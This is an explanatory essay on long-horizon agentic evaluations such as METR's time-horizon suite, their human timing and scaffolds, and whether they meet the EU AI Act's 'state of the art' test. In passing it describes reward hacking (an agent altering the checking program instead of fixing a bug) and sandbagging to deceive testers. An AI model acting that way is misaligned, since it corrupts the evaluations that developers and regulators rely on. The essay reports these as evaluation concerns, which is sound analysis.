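# Long-horizon evaluations of AI agents and the legal standard of "state of the art"

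## What long agentic evaluations are, and what the law asks of them

In a long-horizon agentic evaluation, an AI system works without help through a many-step task that would take a person hours or longer. Researchers run these tests to find out how much work a system can do by itself, and developers and governments use the results to judge how dangerous a new model might be. The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them by methods that reflect "the state of the art". Long agentic tests are obvious candidates, but they are new and their designers keep changing them, so it is harder to say whether they qualify.

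### One task, from start to finish

The best-known results of this kind appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. The page gives debugging a complex system as an example of a typical task that takes several hours. Each repair uncovers another fault, which makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

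A programmer who takes on such a job reads the error messages, makes a guess, changes some code, runs the program again and finds that something else has broken. A language model can't do this alone because it only takes in and produces text. Evaluators therefore combine it with a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), which is software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts. "Agent" here means the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold passes the instructions to the model, which responds with an action, such as a command that starts the failing program. The scaffold executes the command on the test computer and returns the program's output. The model reads the output and writes a fix, which the scaffold applies. The loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches its limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

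The task counts as long because later fixes depend on earlier ones, so by the twentieth fix the agent needs to know what happened at the third. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task. A thousand workers could solve them at the same time, so they amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times.

When the agent stops, a program checks the result and records a pass or a fail. The same agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so the evaluators run each task six times independently. They also look for reward hacking, which is getting a passing score in a way the task's author did not intend. For example, an agent might alter the checking program instead of fixing the bug. Software flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide what to do about them.

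One debugging job is too little to judge a model by, so evaluators compare models on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals need to do it. It pays them to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

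Evaluators fit a curve to the passes, fails and human times, and use it to estimate the headline number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human time, that they predict the model would complete half the time. The 80% horizon works the same way with a stricter success rate. The horizon describes how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new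 to the project, such as a freelancer in the first hours of a contract, and an employee who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

Before the test runs, evaluators try to get the model to show its full ability, which includes choosing the scaffold, prompts and budget. This is called elicitation. METR does it on a small development set of tasks before moving to the larger test set. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but the whole exercise takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to read the suspicious runs. The final number therefore depends on a fair amount of human judgement.

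The suite also has successive versions, with TH1.0 dating from March 2025, TH1.1 from January 2026 and TH2 from November 2026. In May 2026 the organisation added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. This is a symptom of saturation, which occurs when models solve so much of a suite that it no longer measures their limit.

### Who runs the tests, and for which risks

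The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the companies that develop frontier models also run long agentic tests. METR has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that help assess risks from AI autonomy, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It warns readers that its list is not a complete record of the strongest models.

Interest in these tests comes mainly from two risks, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research. Both appear in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that spells out what the AI Act's duties mean for providers. It describes loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as one way this might arise.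 Its list of capabilities that can lead to large-scale risk includes operating autonomously, planning over long horizons and automating AI research and development.

A long debugging task is better evidence of those capabilities than a quiz, because an agent that cannot keep track of its own repairs for an afternoon is unlikely to carry out a research project. But the tests measure only what a model can do. Samwald and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as resisting changes to its goals. A model may have a long time horizon and no such tendency. A long horizon can therefore give a regulator reason to worry about loss of control, but it is weak evidence of whether loss of control will happen.

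The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has also shown interest in the automation of AI research and development. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists it among the subjects of a stocktaking of technical developments that the Office presented to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026.

### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

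Article 55(1)(a), as the European Union enacted it in 2024, requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Points (b) to (d) also require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

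The operative phrase contains two demands, and they pull in different directions.

The phrase "standardised protocols and tools" in Article 55(1)(a) implies settled methods. Two laboratories that follow the same standardised protocol take the same steps in the same order, so a regulator can compare their results. The wording does not obviously require a formal standard, since it does not use "harmonised standard", the Act's defined term for standards from the official European standards bodies. A natural reading is that a protocol can be standardised in the everyday sense, written down and applied in the same way by different people, before any standards body has adopted it. The text does not specify how many people must apply it or for how long.

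"Reflecting the state of the art" requires something current, but the Act's list of definitions does not include the phrase. It most naturally applies to protocols as well as tools. If it applied only to tools, a provider could comply by running an outdated procedure on modern software, which would make little sense in a provision about finding dangers in new models.

A test can be standardised without being state of the art, or the reverse. A procedure that everybody adopted in 2025 and that has since fallen behind is standardised but no longer state of the art. A new test that one laboratory devised last month may be state of the art, but nobody has standardised it yet. This gap matters in agentic evaluation because the field moves quickly. In a slow-moving field it would hardly matter, since good methods would have years to spread before better ones replaced them.

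The legislature clearly knew that measures of AI capability go out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the training-compute threshold, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a procedure that lets it amend technical parts of a law. Article 55(1)(a) names no institution and sets no procedure for updating the state of the art, so the provider has to work out what it is and then defend the answer.

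Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Once one exists, complying with it will give them a presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers their obligations. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer these obligations for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note on the timetable, *AI Act* (2025, revised October 2026).

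### Three standards from a German reactor case

Long before AI, lawmakers had to decide how to write laws about technology that keeps changing, and German law has useful terms for the options. The classic statement of these terms is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978; BVerfGE 49, 89).

In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought that parliament had a duty to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such consequences, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which upheld the statute. In its decision, the Constitutional Court compared three formulas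 that a legislature can use to tie the law to technical progress, each of which requires a different kind of proof.

The lowest standard is the generally accepted rules of technology. An authority or judge applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think. For AI testing, this would mean something like surveying evaluators to learn which methods most of them use and whether they regard those methods as proven. That is comparatively easy to establish, but the Federal Constitutional Court saw a drawback in the fact that the majority view lags behind the technology.

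The state of the art is the middle standard, and a survey of practitioners is no longer enough to decide whether a method meets it. A method may qualify even if most practitioners haven't adopted it, so a judge has to examine the method itself and the evidence that it works, usually with experts on both sides. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that this makes the relevant facts harder for courts and agencies to establish and assess.

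The highest standard, the state of science and technology, follows the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not it is used in practice yet. The court linked this standard to the best possible protection against dangers and risks. If sound research showed that every existing test misses a certain dangerous ability, a provider would have to respond to the finding, even if nobody had yet built a test for it.

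Descriptions of the middle standard, state of the art, seem to conflict on whether a method must have proved itself. In Donald Kommers's English translation of the judgment, state of the art "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation". In German technology law, however, the term usually means advanced methods whose practical suitability is established, even if they are not yet in general use. The two can be reconciled if "practical confirmation" means a track record across the trade, while "practical suitability" means good evidence, perhaps from trials or a few demanding users, that the method works. On that reading, an evaluation method that is only months old could meet the standard, but it would need more support than a promising paper.

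The Federal Constitutional Court also explained why a legislature would choose such open terms. They let the authorities, and the courts if there is a dispute, decide what the law requires and keep it up to date. The court accepted some legal uncertainty because rigid safety rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technical development and the protection of people's rights. The argument applies fairly well to Article 55, except that under the AI Act the provider first judges its own methods and the regulator reviews that judgement. At Kalkar, a public authority examined the plans before it issued a permit.

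None of this binds the EU courts. The German judges were testing a German statute against the German constitution, but Article 55 is EU law, and the EU courts give EU terms their own meaning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses the ordinary method for EU texts to interpret a different part of the Code, on who inside a company answers for managing systemic risk. That method starts with the plain meaning of the words, then turns to the surrounding provisions and related law, and then to the purpose, with regard to proportionality and to the principle that a rule should have practical effect. A three-step scale from German nuclear law has no official place in this method, but it can separate three questions that people tend to confuse when they call a test "state of the art": whether practitioners accept it, whether it works,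 and whether it takes in the latest research.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the large developers use the Code to work out what Article 55 requires of them. Independent experts wrote it, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's official page, still presented the July 2025 text and mentioned no amended version. The signatories listed there included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

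That chapter covers the duties of Article 55, and its glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best ways of assessing and mitigating such risks. Samwald and colleagues thus have their own ranking of standards, which doesn't correspond exactly to the German one.

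The Code's lower step resembles the generally accepted rules in that both rest on acceptance, but the group whose acceptance counts is much smaller. A method that independent evaluators, government institutes and academics all use would not count as best practice in this sense if the providers themselves had not accepted it. The upper step, with its "forefront" of research, seems to go beyond the German middle standard towards the highest one, and the definition does not require anyone to have shown that the method is suitable in practice. A German lawyer and a reader of the Code could therefore mean rather different things by "state of the art".

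The glossary applies only to the chapter and cannot determine what the Act means. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, the definition matters for signatories, because the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations before a model goes on the market. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must also keep track of why they chose a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, so that they can explain the choice to the AI Office on request.

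Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out what a proper evaluation needs. It prescribes no particular test, suite or score. What it prescribes are qualities, beginning with the three that make up "high scientific and technical rigour":

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Evaluators can support it with large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, precautions against test material leaking into training data, and close reading of the records of individual runs.
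- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Here the Code suggests documenting how the test environment departs from real conditions.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. A successful repetition by an independent party is one way to show it. Another is to release the data, the code and the elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office.

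METR already achieves these qualities in part by repeating runs and having people review suspicious ones. It openly acknowledges that external validity is weaker. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score, and in its original study agents did worse on the messier tasks. Reproducibility is also limited because the suite includes private tasks, which METR runs only through services that retain no data. Keeping these tasks secret helps keep answers out of training data and so protects internal validity, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test. The option of a confidential release to the AI Office would ease that problem without removing it, since other researchers would still have to take the result on trust.

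The appendix also requires elicitation to be "at least" state of the art. Providers have to minimise the risk that a test understates the model's abilities, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). The methods Samwald and colleagues list include better scaffolds and tools, more computation while the model works, further training and more careful prompts. The effort must at least match what a relevant malicious user could achieve and the conditions in which people are likely to use the model, including comparable scaffolds and tools.

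The evaluation team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The team needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score. Samwald and colleagues consider an evaluation period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix does not apply to the lighter checks that providers run between full assessments.

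This appendix covers both reproducibility and elicitation, which can conflict. To reproduce a result, an evaluator has to keep the scaffold, prompts and budget exactly as they were, but state-of-the-art elicitation requires replacing them as soon as something better is available. Within a single evaluation, the evaluator can do both by choosing the best available set-up, freezing it and documenting it. The conflict returns when results are compared over a year or two, because a higher score may then come from a better model, a better scaffold or both.

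This difficulty matters in practice because signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and a model that reaches a tier may need stronger safeguards before release. A 50% time horizon is an appealing measure for these tiers because it is a single number in a familiar unit, but a tier set at "40 hours" is meaningful only for a particular task suite, set of human times, scaffold, scoring rule and formula. If evaluators revise any of these, the same model may move above or below the threshold.

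Some part of such an evaluation may stay the same long enough for a legal text to refer to it. This could be the tasks, the times humans take to complete them, the agent's setup, the scoring or the arithmetic. If none of these is stable enough, the law could refer only to a procedure for choosing and updating them.

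## The tasks and the human times behind them

The tasks and their human times look like the easiest parts of a time horizon to keep constant. Models and scaffolds change every few months, but a task is a set of files that can be preserved, and the time a person took to complete it in 2024 won't change. A regulator could in principle fix a list of tasks and times, but its usefulness would depend on how METR chose the tasks and determined the times.

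### Three sources, 228 tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper, uses a suite of tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The third, SWAA ("software atomic actions"), has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because even the easiest HCAST tasks were far too hard for models such as GPT-2 (2019).

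The current version, TH1.1, uses 228 tasks, up from 170, and METR took all the additions from HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 79 families of related tasks among the 228 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make one crossword can often make another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

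In one of the shortest tasks, a SWAA question, the agent has to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a 56-minute task, near the middle of the range, the agent has to work out the rules for converting between two data formats from example files and write a script that applies them. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent has to rewrite parts of a slow program for testing trades to run on a graphics chip, aiming to make the program 30 times faster without losing any functions.

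An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a scoring function, a program that marks the result from 0 to 1. Many scoring functions give only 0 or 1. For the others, METR sets a pass mark, which is also the target that the human testers try to reach. Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, but it limits tasks to those whose answers a program can check.

Most tasks are private to keep them out of training data, and publishing them would do more damage than publishing an ordinary exam. One of the paper's main authors points out, in a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. If a law named a public suite, developers would be able to train their models on it and would have a reason to do so.

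### How METR times people

The professionals METR hires as contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can look for cheating, and on HCAST it discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

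In RE-Bench, contractors get eight hours to score as high as they can, and their average score becomes the pass mark. For the SWAA questions, METR employees answer in a web app designed for precise timing, because the usual set-up adds several seconds to every attempt.

People take very different amounts of time to complete the same task, so METR combines the times from successful attempts using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. One very slow person raises this figure less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

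Suppose four contractors attempt a task. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8. METR drops the failure and takes the geometric mean of the other three times (the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5), so the suite lists the task at 3 hours. If METR counted the fourth contractor as finishing when she gave up, the human time would be the fourth root of 216, or about 3 hours 50 minutes. Even that is probably too low, since she needed more than 8 hours. If she would have finished after 16, the human time would be about 4 hours 34 minutes. Survival analysis, a statistical method for incomplete observations, would use her attempt only as evidence that the task takes longer than 8 hours.

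But suppose the fourth contractor got bored and left after 20 minutes. Her attempt would provide almost no evidence about the task, and counting it as a 20-minute success would cut the human time to 1 hour 44 minutes. This is largely why METR drops failures. Kwa and colleagues found that many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise or giving up for no clear reason. The bonuses also encouraged contractors to guess or quit early so they could move on to tasks they expected to pay more.

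Still, some failures happen because the task is hard, and dropping those makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The bias underestimates the models, since an agent that passes the task in the example gets credit for three hours of human work when four might be fairer.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors themselves, as if they were models, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the bonuses and the irrelevant failures. Even so, METR's professionals didn't reach eight hours by this measure, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't simply mean that an AI has matched a professional who has eight hours.

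### Where nobody has measured the time

When METR lacks a timing for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run that checked whether the task worked. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks (about 12%). Nguyen and Fithian report that TH1.1 uses an expert's value in place of a measurement for 29% of its tasks, or about 66.

Measured human times are scarcest among the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. Only five of the 228 tasks run to 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder. This helps explain METR's warning about measurements above that length.

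Kwa and colleagues checked a few such estimates using SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to make four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes. Two repairs estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours each. Six repairs are too few to settle much, and the contractors didn't know the code, but an estimate can evidently be wrong by a factor of five.

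Measured and estimated times may also err in different directions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that METR mostly stopped its contractors at eight hours. If a task takes a typical engineer ten hours, only unusually fast people can produce a measured time for it, whereas an estimate has no such limit. Task times may therefore rise too sharply where estimates replace measurements, which would make a model that passes that point seem to have improved more than it has.

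METR argues that errors of this kind hardly affect the long-run growth rate. The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so getting some of them wrong by a factor of two barely changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying every human time by a random factor, drawn from the actual spread between contractors, and METR describes the effect on the results as minimal. The argument is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for recent changes of pace. METR's Tom Cunningham has noted that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

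A legal threshold would apply to the level that one model has reached, so a reliable growth rate would not be enough. If experts consistently overestimated the time long tasks take by 50%, a model whose true level was 16 hours would be measured at 24 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These lengths are also estimates. Timing several people on a task costs more when the task is longer, so METR will probably rely more on estimates as models improve.

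### Eight hours for whom?

The human times describe someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both its maintainers and contractors new to the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes before anyone could use it.

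The agents' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a newcomer's time seems to be the better guide to what a model can do. But the models resembled the contractors only partly. Contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, whereas the models had that knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

If the same ratio held for an eight-hour task, someone who knew the project would need about 27 to 96 minutes. That probably overstates the time saved on METR's suite, because its designers chose tasks that need little background, while the repository issues were ordinary work. But background knowledge would still save some time. In a review of 50 recordings, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent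 a substantial part of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

METR's contractors, however, are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times. METR thinks that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

The right reference person depends on the risk. For automating AI research, the natural comparison is with a researcher who already knows the company's code, and an eight-hour horizon overstates how much of that person's day a model could take over. For breaking into an unfamiliar computer network, a skilled newcomer may be a fair comparison. Neither Article 55 nor the Code of Practice specifies which reference person to use.

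### Witkin's objections and METR's replies

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or endanger us. He begins with the tasks, and takes much of his evidence from METR's own list of the tasks' limits. He points out that the tasks are marked automatically and involve no other people, that the agent seldom has to ration anything, that one mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and that little changes in the agent's surroundings unless it acts.

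To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made that its main result. The figure can't hold for short tasks in the paper's current text, which covers newer models, because success rates on messier tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. They rose by as much on the cleaner ones, so METR replies that messiness lowers performance without slowing progress. That answer is reasonable up to a messiness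 of 8, but the suite has no messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the problem lies in the marking, because a benchmark that has to be marked mechanically will favour clear-cut tasks.

Witkin also objects that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have published solutions, which models have probably seen in training. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite. Eleven of these had public solutions, and in ten more the problems were public but the solutions were not. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination, though he counted families, which vary in size, rather than individual tasks. METR's secrecy can't keep models from training on answers that were online before it wrote the tasks. This bias makes the models look better, unlike the bias from the dropped failures.

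Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human testers. METR found 140 of them for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that each task had around three successful attempts. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from so few people to all software engineers. METR doesn't quite do that, since Kwa and colleagues present a time horizon as relative to the testers' skill and background, and acknowledge that each task has few attempts. Their test with random noise is a fair answer to the small numbers, at least for the trend. But it can't detect a bias that all the testers share, and hiring more people from the same network wouldn't remove one.

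Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slow work earned more. Contractors received $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time in hours, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that time. At $80 an hour, on a task that averages four hours, a contractor would earn $160 for succeeding, another $320 for being the fastest, and $80 for each extra hour of work. A contractor who expects to be the fastest therefore has reason to hurry, but one with no hope of that loses little by slowing down. Hourly pay could lengthen the human times while the bonuses and the dropped failures shorten them, and nobody has measured the net effect.

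The net effect could be large by some measures. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses an alternative horizon that depends on where a model's results intersect with the humans'. If well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes by this measure. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026, so, as with the noise test, the trend holds under an assumption that drastically changes the level.

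### Horizons outside software

METR has applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might manage only two and a half to six minutes of visual computer work. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

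The scale may not work at all for some sets of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and METR's author says he doesn't know why there is no correlation.

Judgement is also difficult to place on the scale, though it matters a great deal for automating AI research. In one exercise from the November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A legal text that used a time horizon would therefore have to name the kind of work it applies to, and a long horizon in software would be weak evidence of a long one elsewhere.

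### What a second laboratory would need

If the AI Office asked another laboratory to check METR's scale by rebuilding it, the laboratory could redo the arithmetic straight away, because METR publishes its data and analysis code. Nguyen and Fithian have already used these to reanalyse all 228 tasks. Running new agents on the tasks is harder, because METR has released only part of HCAST. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on the time horizons of models that answer without written reasoning, uses the released part, which covers 11 of 78 families. Its human times range from 1 minute to seven and a half hours, and the longest is just short of the range where METR has the fewest measured times.

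With confidential access to the private tasks, the laboratory could repeat the runs, but it would still rely on METR's human times. Checking those times would mean paying people to attempt the tasks. The original study used over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, which at $50 to $100 an hour comes to roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. Four eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would add 832 hours, and many of those attempts would fail. The laboratory would also need METR's rules on whom to hire, how to pay them, which failures to disregard and when to prefer an estimate.

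The laboratory could avoid the secrecy by writing its own tasks, but METR has no strict criteria for what belongs in the suite. METR thinks the tasks it added for TH1.1 probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and adding them changed its estimate of how fast models are improving. The laboratory's tasks could easily differ more. To compare its hours with METR's, it would have to run the same agents on both suites and time the same group of people on a sample of tasks from each.

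## How the agent's setup changes the result

Two laboratories that use METR's tasks and human completion times can still get different results from the same model. Each laboratory chooses its own scaffold, prompts and token limit, and these choices can affect whether the model passes a task.

### From a simple loop to Triframe

ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, is little more than the loop in the debugging example. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model its instructions and a record of everything so far. ReAct has no separate stage for planning or checking, so a wrong guess about the bug is usually revealed by the next error message.

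The record keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the scaffold needs a rule for when the record no longer fits. It can delete the oldest entries, which may include the reason an earlier fix failed, or have the model replace them with a summary, a method known as compaction.

METR's own scaffold, Triframe, makes more model calls before each action. It calls the model once as an advisor, which proposes a strategy, then several times in parallel as actors, which each propose an action. Further parallel calls rate the proposals, and Triframe executes only the highest-rated one. In the debugging example, one actor might propose rewriting a function and another might propose logging its inputs first. A low rating can stop the rewrite before it breaks anything, but every step uses more tokens.

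Programmers mostly use commercial scaffolds, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a loop, but its main agent can start more agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long jobs. Each company has optimised its scaffold for its own models.

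### Do commercial scaffolds do better?

METR uses development tasks to choose a scaffold that suits each model and to fix anything that causes failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool that returns garbled output. Keeping these tasks separate from the test set helps avoid fitting the scaffold to quirks of the test tasks. After the test runs, METR checks whether the token limit was high enough.

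Some readers doubt the results because METR mostly uses the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, while companies have put far more work into their own products. To check this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the time-horizon suite, then compared the results with the models' earlier ones in ReAct and Triframe, respectively. METR added messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left, read the transcripts of tasks where the commercial scaffold did much worse, and corrected the scores of right answers that the marking software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

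Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better. METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results at random and recalculates both horizons to see how often one is longer. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which hints that Triframe suited GPT-5 better but doesn't establish it.

The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers gave no advantage here. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer at the keyboard would probably have sent it back, but METR's tasks have nobody in that role.

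METR also considered whether the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed its preliminary time horizon.

This is decent evidence that METR isn't missing a large improvement available to anyone who downloads a commercial product. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds don't matter, because the test could easily miss a modest difference. The tester concluded only that the scaffolds make no "huge difference", and doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model built for Codex, would more than double the horizon. A factor of two hardly matters to a trend that spans several years, but it would move a model across many legal thresholds.

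METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, testing both models with the same scaffold would put one at a disadvantage.

### A larger gap on everyday research tasks

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on a different kind of test. GAIA's questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out.

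On the harder of the two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds was largest for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, at 23 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the more structured scaffolds than the other Claude models did, while GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

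A software fault crashed many of the Claude runs in the two structured scaffolds, and Starace's 28-point figure excludes those runs. With the crashes counted as failures, the gap for Opus was 14 points, and it stayed close to that when Starace compared only questions that every combination had completed at least once. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which may have made explicit planning more useful than it would be in normal use. Starace also warns that the planner, actor and rater design differs substantially from METR's Triframe, despite sounding similar.

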